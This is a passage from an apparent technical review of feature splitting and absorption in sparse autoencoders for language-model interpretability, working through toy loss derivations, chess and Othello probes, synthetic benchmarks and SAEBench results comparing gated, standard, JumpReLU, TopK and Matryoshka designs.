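The SAE can also move towards this solution gradually. Let the first row be w₁ − δw₂ and let the second latent carry a share δ of the general direction, where δ runs from 0 (separate) to 1 (fully absorbed). With directions of length 1, the average L1 is

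0.20 + 0.05 × (1 − δ + √(1 + δ²))

This falls continuously, from 0.30 at δ = 0 to 0.281 at 0.5 and 0.271 at 1. In Chanin and colleagues' proof, the second direction can grow longer than 1, so their total falls to 0.25, but the conclusion is the same. L0, by contrast, stays at 0.30 until δ reaches 1 and then drops to 0.25.

With full absorption, L1 falls by 2 − √2, or about 0.59, for each input that contains the specific concept. Absorbing "starts with S" into a common word therefore reduces total L1 more than absorbing it into a rare one, provided that the common word has its own latent. Making the general concept more common doesn't change the reduction.

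Training isn't guaranteed to find the lower-loss solution, but it did in Chanin and colleagues' toy experiment. A standard SAE with four latents recovered four concepts perfectly when they occurred independently, but learned the absorbed solution when one of them implied another.

They also found absorption in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty. That experiment had 12 concepts, and the SAE could use an average of two latents per input. The general concept was present in 40% of inputs, the specific one in 60% of those, and each of the other ten in 15% of all inputs. With a separate latent for each concept, an average of 0.40 + 0.24 + 1.50 = 2.14 latents would be active, which is over the limit. With absorption the average is 1.90, which is within it.

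### The gated loss gives the same reward

The following derivation combines the two papers and appears in neither. The gated loss penalizes the positive part of each gate's pre-activation, so we can put the two solutions above into the gate and compare them.

For separate latents, let the gate's rows be w₁ and w₂, with no biases. The pre-activations are 1 and 0 on w₁, and 1 and 1 on w₁ + w₂. For absorbed latents, use the rows w₁ − w₂ and √2 w₂. The pre-activations are then 1 and 0 on w₁, and 0 and √2 on w₁ + w₂. If the magnitudes use the same rows without rescaling, both the real reconstruction and the auxiliary one are perfect in each case. Only the sparsity term differs:

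- Separate latents: 0.30λ
- Absorbed latents: 0.271λ

These are the standard SAE's penalties. The result also holds without perfect auxiliary reconstruction. If the pre-activations are free to shrink and λ is 1, the sparsity and auxiliary terms on w₁ + w₂ add up to 1.5 for separate latents and about 1.16 for absorbed ones, which are also the values of a standard SAE's whole loss on that input. The gated SAE's magnitudes can be exactly right in both solutions, so correcting them doesn't reduce this difference in loss.

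A direct penalty on L0, which JumpReLU SAEs use instead of L1, also rewards absorption. With absorption, each input that contains both concepts needs one active latent instead of two, which lowers the average penalty by 0.05λ.

This comparison ranks two solutions but doesn't predict how often training will reach each one. In a gated SAE, the auxiliary term doesn't train the decoder, and the thresholds can settle at different values, so two designs could absorb concepts at different rates even if absorption lowers their loss equally. But gating doesn't remove the incentive to absorb concepts, so any improvement would have to come from how training proceeds.

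### Partial absorption and what a threshold does to it

So far, every concept has had a strength of exactly 1, which isn't realistic. When Chanin and colleagues let the general concept's strength vary around 1, with a variance of 0.1, the general latent no longer switched off completely. They call this partial absorption.

| Strength of general concept | Strength of specific concept | General latent | Specific latent |
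|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 1.26 |

The specific latent has only one direction, so it always adds the two concepts in the same proportion. If an activation of 1.27 includes 1 unit of the specific concept, it also includes about 0.78 of the general one, since √(1 + 0.78²) ≈ 1.27. The general latent adds the rest, which is 1.00 − 0.78 = 0.22 in the second row and 0.90 − 0.78 = 0.12 in the third. In the last row, the specific latent supplies slightly too much of the general concept, and the general latent is off.

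The general latent's activation therefore no longer measures the strength of the general concept. In the third row, the concept has 90% of its usual strength but the latent has 12% of its usual activation, so the 0.12 does not indicate low confidence or a faint instance of the concept.

A threshold can turn partial absorption into full absorption by removing the general latent's remaining signal. With a threshold of 0.3, that latent outputs zero in the last three rows. This also removes a correction that the reconstruction was using, which creates some pressure during training to lower the threshold or change the specific latent's share. Which of these happens depends on the penalty.

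The one-latent calculation gives a rough comparison of the designs. With the specific latent held fixed, the general latent has 0.22 left to explain. Standard and gated SAEs both turn the general latent off if λ/2 is above 0.22. With λ = 0.3, both keep it on, but the standard SAE outputs 0.07 and the gated SAE outputs the full 0.22. So gating makes partial absorption easier to see without making it rarer. Under an L0 penalty, the general latent stays off unless 0.22² ≈ 0.05 is greater than λ.

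Thresholds can also affect how much absorption researchers measure. Chanin and colleagues' original measure counts a case only if the main latents are completely off. A design that sets an activation of 0.22 to zero could get a worse score than one that keeps it, even though the specific latent has taken over the same share of the concept in both.

Partial absorption can occur even when the specific concept sometimes appears without the general one. In another toy experiment, the specific concept occurred with the general one 95% of the time and alone 5% of the time. The general latent's activation was only 0.67 when both were present, and the specific latent's was 0.95 when its concept occurred alone. These figures imply that the specific latent's direction contained about 0.3 of the general concept, so the reconstruction included some of the general concept even when it was absent. Since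 many related concepts usually occur together without either implying the other, absorption could extend well beyond strict hierarchies such as spelling.

### One geometric account of both problems

Jin and colleagues treat splitting and absorption as one process, in which part of a concept moves from its own latent to another one. On inputs where this happens, let the concept have strength z₁ and let everything else that the second latent represents have strength z₂, in a perpendicular direction. A number α between 0 and 1 gives the share of the concept that moves:

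first latent = (1 − α)z₁

second latent = √((αz₁)² + z₂²)

At α = 0 the first latent carries the whole concept, at α = 1 the second does, and values in between describe partial absorption. The reconstruction is the same for every α as long as the ratio of z₁ to z₂ is constant across inputs. When the ratio varies, a single direction can't fit all the inputs, which is why the general latent had to make corrections in the toy experiment.

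If z₁ and z₂ are both 1, absorption reduces the total activation from 2 at α = 0 to 1.62 at α = 0.5 and 1.41 at α = 1. If z₂ is 0 instead, which is a pure split, the total is 1 at every α. Jin and colleagues state that L1 and TopK strictly favour both splitting and absorption, but by their formula the strict preference holds only when z₂ is greater than zero. In a pure split, moving the whole concept to another latent changes neither the L1 penalty nor the number of active latents.

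One paper attributes both splitting and absorption to L1 and TopK being calculated separately for each input, so neither depends on which latent represented the same concept on other inputs. It proposes adding a penalty calculated across a batch. For each latent, the penalty is the square root of the sum of its squared activations over all inputs in the batch.

In the earlier splitting example, a concept occurs at strength 1 in 25 inputs. A single latent has a batch penalty of √25 = 5. If one child handles 20 of the inputs and another handles 5, the total is √20 + √5 ≈ 6.71, so splitting now increases the penalty. In the absorption example, 20 inputs contain w₁ alone and 5 contain both concepts. The penalty is √25 + √5 ≈ 7.24 for separate latents and √20 + √10 ≈ 7.63 for fully absorbed ones.

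In this example, the batch penalty is still lower with partial absorption than with none, reaching its minimum of about 7.07 when α is 1/3. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that more absorption is guaranteed to raise the penalty only under a certain condition. In SAEs with 65,536 latents, 88.1% of 4,555 absorption pairs met that condition. The penalty has to be selective, because it would otherwise push unrelated concepts into the same latent. Jin and colleagues apply it to each latent and the one whose direction is most similar, and weight it by how similar the two directions are.

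### Whether a divided dictionary is wrong

One could reply that a divided dictionary may still describe the language model correctly. The split and absorbed solutions above reconstruct every activation vector exactly. If a later layer computes how far the vector extends along w₁, it gets the same number whichever latents were used to reconstruct the vector. On this view, it is a mistake to expect one latent per concept.

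In the model of Suvorikova and colleagues, a one-to-one comparison can miss most of a parent latent's children. Suppose three children account for 60%, 30% and 10% of the parent's energy, meaning its average squared activation. The similarity between the parent's activations and each child's is the square root of that share, or about 0.77, 0.55 and 0.32. A researcher who required a similarity above 0.7 would match only the first child. Suvorikova and colleagues instead let a latent match several others in fractions, and the three children's fractions add up to the whole parent. In the absorption example, the same method assigns 80% of the general latent's energy to its counterpart and 20% to the latent that absorbed it. These exact figures hold only when the latents involved are considered on their own, because in a full dictionary all the other latents compete for the same matches.

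The arrangement of a concept's examples can also make a split unavoidable. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, define a concept as a set of examples and ask when latents can pick out exactly that set. A ReLU latent fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary. If a concept's examples form two clusters with other inputs between them, no single latent can cover both clusters without firing on the inputs in between. A gate with shared weights doesn't help, because its threshold shifts the boundary but leaves it flat. Two latents, one for each cluster, may then describe the concept most accurately.

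Zhang and colleagues also show that several latents together can represent a concept that none of them represents alone, but they require all of the chosen latents to fire. The children in a split never fire together, so recovering their concept requires checking whether *any* of them fires. Zhang and colleagues conclude that splitting can reduce the number of latents that respond to several concepts, but that it doesn't always work, especially when a specific concept has to be separated from the rest of a general one.

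Jin and colleagues object that even interpretable fragments hide the broader concept that the language model uses, and take up latents that could have represented something new. The first objection depends on whether the model does use the broader concept. If it handles algebra and geometry separately, a single "mathematics" latent would describe it less accurately than two separate latents would.

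The reply is weaker for absorption, because an observer has no simple rule such as "algebra or geometry" for choosing which latents to combine. The weights do contain some evidence of absorption. When the two latents are separate, each one's encoder row points in the same direction as its decoder column. In the absorbed solution, the row and column are 45 degrees apart for both latents, because the general latent's encoder subtracts the specific concept and the specific latent's decoder includes the general one. Chanin and colleagues suggest that this mismatch might be used to detect absorption or to recover the hierarchy of concepts behind it, but they caution that encoders and decoders can differ for other reasons.

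## Tests where the true features are known

The training loss favors dividing a concept, but researchers have to examine trained SAEs to learn how often this happens. To count divided concepts, they need a list of the concepts the network represents, and nobody has one for ordinary text. If an SAE has no latent for sarcasm, the SAE may have missed the concept, or the language model may have no direction for it.

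The usual scores don't solve this problem. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with decoder directions that started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) The latents of one such SAE averaged 0.88 on an automated interpretability test, against 0.90 for its unrestricted counterpart. The restriction is fairly loose, since a direction that starts out perpendicular to a concept can still reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. Still, a score that hardly changes when an SAE's directions are restricted this way is poor evidence that the directions are right.

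Researchers have found two ways to get a list of the true features. They can study a model of a board game, where the moves determine what is on the board, or they can generate artificial activations from features they chose.

### Chess and Othello

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied two small language models, one trained on 16 million human games of chess and the other on 20 million random games of Othello, in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. The models' input is only a list of moves, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", not the board. But linear probes, simple classifiers trained on labelled examples, can recover almost the whole board from the activation vectors in a middle layer. The models evidently track the position, and replaying the moves gives the true position.

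The team defined a board property as a yes-or-no question about the position, such as whether there is a white knight on f3. Twelve kinds of chess piece on 64 squares give 768 of these properties, and two colours of disc give 128 for Othello. For chess they added strategic properties, such as whether the player to move is in check. They trained more than 500 SAEs for each game, with 4,096 or 8,192 latents, and scored them with two measures.

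Both measures use the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a detector's firings that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases it catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Coverage finds the best F1 score that any single latent achieves for each property, then averages those scores over all properties. Board reconstruction allows several latents per property. It first uses 1,000 games to find every latent that is at least 95% precise for a property. On another 1,000 games, it then counts the property as present whenever any of those latents fires.

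Suppose a knight stands on f3 in 100 positions, and three latents fire on 40, 35 and 25 of them, with no overlap and no false firings. The best single latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.4, so its F1 is 0.57. Together the three fire on all 100 positions, for an F1 of 1. The split therefore lowers the coverage score, which uses only the best latent, but not the board reconstruction score, which combines all three.

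The best scores for the position of pieces and discs were:

| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| SAEs on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

The SAEs hold most of the information about the board but seldom represent a property with a single latent. A latent with no false firings and an F1 of 0.48 would catch only about 32% of its cases. Karvonen and colleagues explain that many latents respond to a configuration, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. Such a latent reliably indicates the knight but fires in only some of the positions where the knight is on f3. An appendix gives lower best scores for chess pieces, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction, which is a smaller but still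 large gap.

Coverage may be low because the property is split or absorbed, or because its best latent fires on too many other positions, and the score doesn't distinguish between these. The cause may also lie in the chess model rather than the SAE. Even a linear probe detects forks (one piece attacking two others) with an F1 of only 0.68, so the model may not represent forks as a direction.

High scores can also mislead. The team left out pieces on their starting squares, because a latent that only tracks how far the game has gone can predict them. An SAE on the first layer, which contains very little information about the board, scored 0.52 on reconstruction with those pieces included and 0.01 without them. Scores for some strategic properties still have this weakness. For "the player to move has a queen", the best latent scored 0.96 on the trained chess model and 0.93 on one with random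 weights.

### A gate or a different penalty

The board-game SAEs came in four versions, standard and gated, each with and without a training method called p-annealing. This method replaces the L1 penalty with

λ(f₁ᵖ + f₂ᵖ + … + f_Mᵖ)

and lowers p from 1, which is the ordinary L1 penalty, to 0.2 by the end of training. At p = 0.2, an activation of 10 costs only about 1.6 times as much as an activation of 1, so the penalty comes close to counting active latents.

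The change also reduces shrinkage. L1 pulls every positive activation down with the same force. At p = 0.2, the pull on an activation of 10 is about 0.03 times λ, while the pull on an activation of 0.1 is about 1.26 times λ, so strong activations keep nearly their full size and weak ones tend to disappear. Training starts at a higher p because starting at 0.2 makes it more likely to get stuck in a poor solution. The team also adjusts λ as p falls to keep the penalty's overall strength roughly steady. In a gated SAE, the new penalty replaces L1 on the gate's pre-activation.

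The paper reports that standard SAEs with p-annealing consistently did better than those with a constant L1 penalty, and that their coverage was comparable to that of gated SAEs. P-annealing and gating improved γ, the measure of shrinkage, by similar amounts. In chess, gated SAEs recovered more of the model's loss than standard SAEs with p-annealing did, but their coverage was no better.

Changing the penalty on a standard SAE improves coverage about as much as adding a gate, so the gain doesn't require a gate. Reduced shrinkage is a plausible shared cause. If so, it probably works by changing which directions the SAE learns, because correcting the strengths after training achieved little in the rescale-and-shift control described earlier.

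The comparison can't isolate the gate completely, because the two designs also have different losses. As the paper writes them, the standard SAE minimises the length of the reconstruction error and the gated SAE minimises its square. The written results also don't rank the gated SAEs with p-annealing separately, so it's unclear whether a gate adds anything once p-annealing has changed the penalty.

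SAEs with 8,192 latents had better coverage and board reconstruction than those with 4,096, though the two sizes did not differ on the older measures, L0 and loss recovered. This goes against the expectation that larger SAEs mostly split concepts further, because coverage should have fallen if the extra latents had mainly divided properties that already had a good latent.

A knight is either on f3 or it isn't, so for board properties like this, no activation magnitude is more correct than another as long as the latent fires. Coverage also converts each activation to on or off, so the test mainly measures selection. To do this, it tries cut-offs from 0 to 90% of the latent's maximum and keeps the best, which was usually 0, 10 or 20%. This helps standard SAEs, because a cut-off chosen afterwards can remove weak false firings that a gate's threshold would have removed already, and it makes one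 possible advantage of gating harder to see.

### Artificial activations with 16,384 features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) builds activation vectors as sums of known directions with known strengths, so the true features are known. By contrast, the properties of a chess position can be listed, but a language model may not give each one a direction. The paper compares standard, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and matching pursuit SAEs, but not gated SAEs.

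Their standard data set has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The most common feature fires on about 40% of inputs and the rarest on about one in 2,000. About two thirds of the features belong to 128 family trees, in which a child can fire only when its parent does and at most one child of a parent fires at a time. "Dog" and "bird" could be two such children of "animal". A child also fires more strongly when its parent does. Weak correlations also link features across the data set, and an average of 34 features are active on each input. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for real language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

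Two of the designs are new to this report. A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct the input separately from its first 128, first 512, first 2,048 and all 4,096 latents, which encourages it to put common, general concepts in the early latents. A matching pursuit SAE has no encoder and chooses latents one at a time, much like the optimiser Lewis Smith used to compare dictionaries.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat each latent as a detector for the feature that its direction matches best, and average the F1 scores. They also compute a mean correlation coefficient (MCC) by pairing each latent with a different feature and averaging the cosine similarities of the pairs. Splitting tends to lower both scores because, if three latents share one feature, each has poor recall and only one can be paired with that feature.

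Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best, with an F1 of up to about 0.88, but reconstructed the vectors poorly. Matching pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but recovered the features poorly. JumpReLU and BatchTopK fell in between on both measures, with almost identical F1 scores at an L0 of 20 and 25. Linear probes reached an F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the vectors contained information that the SAEs failed to extract.

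When the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, the features had to overlap more, and most designs reconstructed the vectors less well. Matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed them better, but their F1 and MCC fell. They were using accidental overlaps between directions to fit the vectors without finding the features. This somewhat supports the earlier worry that a search algorithm can be "too strong", and it means that an optimiser's good reconstruction is weak evidence that its dictionary is correct.

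Sparsity also affected the results, with a higher L0 raising recall and lowering precision. An SAE that uses more latents per input can therefore cover more of a feature's cases, but with more false firings.

These results don't show how gated SAEs rank. The JumpReLU scores can't be used in place of gated ones, because the two designs performed differently in *Jumping Ahead* even though their encoders are equivalent.

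### Other synthetic tests

Korznikov and colleagues built a simpler data set, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. The features fire independently, with about 20 active per input, and vary in strength. The team trained JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and TopK SAEs, but again no gated one. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the true values.

When every feature was equally common, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance in the vectors but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK matched 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8, while TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The team attributes this to TopK's strict limit on active latents, which makes it harder for training to fit the data in some other way.

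In a more realistic version, some features fired on about 6% of inputs and others on only a few in a million. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. No feature in this data set implies another, so absorption can't explain the poor recovery. The way an SAE limits its active latents can evidently have a large effect on recovery but little effect on its reconstruction score.

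The recovery rate of 7–9% and the F1 of 0.88 aren't directly comparable. Korznikov and colleagues calculate the recovery rate over all the features in the data, while *SynthSAEBench* averages F1 over latents, so a feature that no latent matches doesn't lower the score. The tests also use different numbers of dimensions, and random directions overlap more in 100 dimensions than in 768.

*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* does test a gated design on synthetic data, but on the narrower problem of concepts with two opposite ends.

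### Assumptions built into the data

The true features in synthetic data are known because someone chose them, so a test shows only how an SAE handles those choices. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that every feature is a single direction, and acknowledge that they don't know how many features, or how much correlation and hierarchy, would be realistic. They consider their benchmark a minimum requirement, because an SAE design that fails when the assumptions behind SAEs hold exactly is unlikely to work on a real language model.

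That argument is reasonable, but their data isn't easier than a language model in every respect. The researchers estimate that its features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. A larger model has more dimensions and so less overlap. The data may also suit some designs better than others. The first block of the Matryoshka SAE has 128 latents, the same as the number of family trees in the data. The Matryoshka SAE kept its lead when the researchers varied the depth of the trees, the correlations and the firing rates, so this match is unlikely to fully explain the lead.

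These tests also assume that each feature corresponds to one human concept. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) relaxes this assumption by defining some concepts as combinations of features. "The letter L", for example, might be "capital L or lower-case l". A perfect SAE, with one latent for each true feature, would then appear to split the concept. Chanin used such tasks on 35 synthetic SAEs, from the same five designs, to check whether scores in SAEBench, a benchmark for real language models, track how well an SAE recovers the true features. The tasks also show why a test with known features can't settle which concepts should have a single latent.

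### When strengths vary widely

One experiment in *SynthSAEBench* tested the effect of variation in feature strength. The features normally have average strengths of 4 to 5 and vary moderately around them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave every feature the same standard deviation and raised it from 0.5 to 10. F1 fell for every design when the standard deviation was large, because faint instances of a feature are hard to distinguish from interference. Some of the fall may be an artefact, because at a standard deviation of 10 the formula for strengths sets about a third of them to zero, but the paper's definition still counts those features as firing.

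The learned directions, by contrast, matched the true ones better, and standard SAEs had the best MCC. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't know why. MCC compares only directions, so shrinkage doesn't lower it, but the result is still surprising if you expect accurate strengths to lead to better directions. It is unknown whether a gated SAE would match or beat the standard one here.

None of the benchmark's measures checks whether a latent's magnitude follows the true strength of its feature. The data records the strength of every feature on every input, so this would be easy to check. A researcher could compare the latent's magnitude with the feature's strength on every input where the feature is present, including those where the latent stays off. This would test selection and degree together.

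## Splitting and absorption measured in language models

A few concepts in ordinary text are easy to check, such as a word's first letter. Language models can usually name that letter, and linear probes can read it from their activation vectors. Researchers therefore use first letters as a small set of known concepts for measuring splitting and absorption in real models.

### The first-letter test

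Chanin and colleagues show Gemma 2 2B a few examples, such as "tartan" with the letter T and "mirth" with the letter M, followed by a new word such as "dog". They take the activation vector at the token "dog" and test an SAE in four steps:

1. Train a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the tokens, and keep the other 20% for the test. The probe's weights give a direction for "starts with D".
2. Find the main latents, meaning the one or few latents that best detect the letter.
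3. Collect the misses, which are tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fires.
4. For each miss, estimate how much worse the model would do at naming the letter if each active latent were zero. If one latent matters far more than any other and its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe's, count the miss as an absorption.

The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of tokens the probe classifies correctly. If the probe is right about 1,000 S-words, the main latents miss 80 of them, and a single other latent replaces them in 30 of those 80, the absorption rate is 3%. The other 50 misses don't count, although several latents together might be replacing the main ones in some of them.

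The fourth step provides evidence that the model uses the absorbed information. In the "short" example, zeroing the "short" latent had a much larger effect than zeroing any other. The effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the part of the latent's direction along the "starts with S" probe. The model was therefore getting the first letter of "short" from a latent that appears to be about one word. The main "starts with S" latent had an F1 of 0.81, so it could easily be mistaken for a good detector with a little noise.

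Chanin and colleagues ran the test on hundreds of SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs from Google DeepMind. None detected first letters as well as the linear probes did. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including standard and TopK SAEs they trained on smaller models. They did not test a gated SAE, but the JumpReLU results show that a separate threshold for each latent doesn't prevent absorption.

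The test probably undercounts absorption because it ignores partial cases and those where several latents share the absorbed concept. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer, so changing the original token has little effect.

### Counting splits

Chanin and colleagues allow a letter to have several main latents, to avoid treating harmless splits as absorption. They train a classifier on the best latent, then on the best two, and so on. Each added latent counts as part of a split if it raises F1 by more than 0.03. The letter "L" gets two main latents in one SAE because the capital and lower-case latents detect it much better together than either does alone. They chose 0.03 after inspecting cases like this, where F1 rose by 0.05 to 0.1.

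This rule detects large pieces but can miss small ones. In an extreme case, suppose 100 latents each fire on a different 1% of a letter's words, with no false firings. One latent has an F1 of 0.020 and two have 0.039, so the gain is below 0.03 and the count stops at one. This completely fragmented concept would get the same split count as a whole one, and only its very low F1 would distinguish them.

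### Measuring partial absorption

In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues replace the fourth step with a calculation that works at every layer. It measures how much each active latent adds to the reconstruction along the probe's direction. Let M be the total from the main latents and A the total from other latents that add a positive amount. Then

absorption score = A / (A + M)

A token gets this score if the probe classifies it correctly and the main latents supply less of the letter's direction than the real activation vector contains. Otherwise it scores zero. The benchmark averages these scores over tokens.

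In the earlier toy example of partial absorption, the general latent supplied 0.22 of its concept and the specific latent supplied 0.78. The new score for that input is 0.78, whereas the original measure would give zero.

The new score is also more permissive. According to an earlier description by Karvonen and colleagues, the December 2024 version counted a latent as absorbing only if it had a cosine similarity of at least 0.025 with the probe and supplied at least 40% of the letter's direction. The later paper drops both minimums, so accidental overlaps also count. For example, if the main latent supplies 8 units and 40 unrelated latents supply 0.05 each, the score is 2/10, or 0.2, even though no latent has taken over the concept.

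Shrinkage can also affect how gated and standard SAEs compare on this score. With λ = 0.3, the general latent in the toy example outputs 0.07 in a standard SAE and 0.22 in a gated one. If the specific latent supplies 0.78 in both, the standard SAE scores 0.92 and the gated SAE scores 0.78. If the specific latent also shrinks in the standard SAE, that SAE's score falls to about 0.85. The gated SAE still gets the better, lower score because its activation strengths are more accurate, even though both SAEs divide the concept in the same way. This calculation is not part of SAEBench, and it doesn't show how large the effect is in real SAEs.

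Measuring a direction in the reconstruction may also give a different result from measuring what the model uses. *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, a self-published audit by kubadvorak, applied both to whether a word starts with a capital letter. The projection-based measure, which looked for a single dominant latent, found absorption in 12% of 130 cases, compared with 3% for random directions. The ablation-based measure found none in 727 tokens on Gemma 2 2B or in 273 on Gemma 2 9B.

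The larger model answered the capitalisation question correctly 91% of the time, and the ablation measure detected absorption of first letters at the same layer, so neither the model's inability to answer nor a broken measure explains the zeros. More likely, capitalisation is spread over several latents, so one latent can lie along the probe's direction without the model relying on it alone. The audit had enough data for only one property besides spelling, and it tested a stricter projection measure than the one in the SAEBench paper. Its results are a reason to be cautious about absorption scores for concepts other than letters, but they don't overturn the first-letter results.

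### How gated SAEs compare

For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs: standard, p-annealed, gated, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. They used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, and trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and target L0 values from 20 to 640.

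Besides absorption and reconstruction, the benchmark includes several tests of whether a few latents capture a concept:

- Sparse probing picks the latent whose average activation differs most between texts with and without a concept, then trains a classifier on it. The 35 tasks include recognising a person's profession and the language of a text.
- Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on, for example, male professors and female nurses, so it has learned gender along with profession. The experimenter zeroes a few latents related to gender and measures how much better the classifier recognises professions in a balanced sample.
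- Targeted probe perturbation zeroes the latents for one class, such as dentists, and checks whether only the classifier for that class gets worse.
- RAVEL transfers latent values from one entity to another. A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still answer that Parisians speak French.

The two tests that zero latents are particularly relevant to splitting, since any piece of the concept left active lowers the score.

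The paper plots the scores and describes their order in words. For SAEs with 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, it supports these comparisons:

| Test | Gated SAE | Standard SAE | Best design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | Better than standard, worse than p-annealed | Worst | Matryoshka |
| Sparse probing with one latent | Close to most other designs | Best overall when L0 is above 200 | Matryoshka at or near the top at usual L0 values |
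| Spurious correlation removal | Better than standard | Worst | Matryoshka |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Better than standard | Worst | Matryoshka |
| RAVEL | Better than standard | Worst | Matryoshka |
| Loss recovered, L0 below 100 | Behind BatchTopK, TopK and JumpReLU | Worst | BatchTopK |

The table lists the best designs at L0 values of roughly 40 to 200, except where it gives another range. Karvonen and colleagues add that the benchmark often can't clearly separate gated, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and p-annealed SAEs. A gated SAE therefore seems to divide concepts less than a standard SAE, but no less than other designs that improve reconstruction.

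The p-annealed SAE has no gate, but it consistently had less absorption than the gated SAE. The gated SAE recovered more of the model's loss. An SAE therefore doesn't need a gate to have less absorption than a standard SAE, and better reconstruction doesn't guarantee less absorption. The chess and Othello experiments also suggested this.

The standard SAE's poor result depends on how well it was trained. In the December 2024 version of the benchmark, standard SAEs appeared to have less absorption than other designs. After the researchers improved the training method, standard SAEs had the most. The researchers believe the earlier SAEs scored well because many of their latents were dead. This is plausible because a dead latent for "short" can't absorb "starts with S". A low absorption score can therefore be a sign that an SAE has failed to learn specific concepts.

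The tests that use labelled concepts gave substantially different results on Pythia-160M, and the Matryoshka SAE's advantage in removing spurious correlations disappeared. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such a small model represents concepts such as professions and spelling too weakly for these tests. If so, the Gemma results are more informative, but they come from one layer of one model.

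### How nested training keeps general concepts whole

The Matryoshka SAE led on five of the eight SAEBench measures, even though its reconstruction was slightly worse than several other designs'. Its advantage probably comes from its training loss, which sums the reconstruction errors of nested groups of latents, from the smallest group to the whole dictionary.

Consider the earlier absorption example, with a general direction w₁ and a specific direction w₂. Suppose the general latent is in the smallest group and the specific latent is outside it. When both concepts are present, the squared errors are:

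| | Smallest group alone | All latents |
|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | 1 | 0 |
| Absorbed latents | 2 | 0 |

If the specific latent absorbs the general concept, the general latent switches off and the smallest group loses w₁ as well as w₂. The error rises by 1, and it rises again in every other group that lacks the specific latent. With both concepts present in 5% of inputs, absorption adds at least 0.05 to the average loss but lowers the L1 penalty by only 0.029λ. The Matryoshka SAEs in SAEBench use BatchTopK instead of L1, so absorption frees a place for another latent, and its benefit depends on how useful that latent is.

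The small group also discourages splitting. In the earlier mathematics example, one general latent reconstructs algebra and geometry with an average squared error of 0.125. If the group has room for only one latent and uses it for algebra alone, the error is 0 on algebra and 1.25 on geometry, for an average of 0.625, so the general latent is the better choice. Larger groups can then add latents for algebra and geometry without removing the general one.

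Nested training only partly protects against absorption. If a general latent and a specific one first appear in the same group, no smaller group uses the general latent without the specific one, so absorption adds no extra reconstruction error. Nested training also uses the early latents in several reconstructions at once, which plausibly explains the lower overall accuracy. At L0 values above 200, Matryoshka SAEs often had no advantage on SAEBench.

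Unlike nested groups, gating does not discourage a specific latent from replacing a general one. Both error terms in the gated loss use the complete set of latents, so the replacement need not increase either error. A researcher could combine nested groups with a gated encoder, but the SAEBench comparison does not include this combination.

### Width and sparsity

Absorption is generally worse in wider dictionaries. On SAEBench, it increased for every SAE design as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. A wider SAE has room for more latents that respond to individual words, and each of these can represent its word's first letter in place of the latent for that letter.

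Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs of every width on the same amount of data, so poorer training of the wider ones could account for some of the difference. But they also found more absorption at larger widths in Gemma Scope, whose dictionaries range from 16,000 to a million latents. The problem therefore doesn't seem specific to their own training runs.

A low L0 increases absorption too. On Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,000 latents, kubadvorak found that the absorption rate for first letters fell from 12.7% at an L0 of 22 to 1.0% at an L0 of 445. Absorption should have risen with L0 if accidental overlaps between directions were the main cause, because more active latents mean more overlaps.

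Chanin and colleagues found that the letter latents in SAEs with a high L0 caught more of the right words but also fired on more wrong ones. Letter detection was best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and at about 50 to 100 in later layers. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise across all their tests. Using a gated SAE's better reconstruction to lower L0 may therefore increase absorption.

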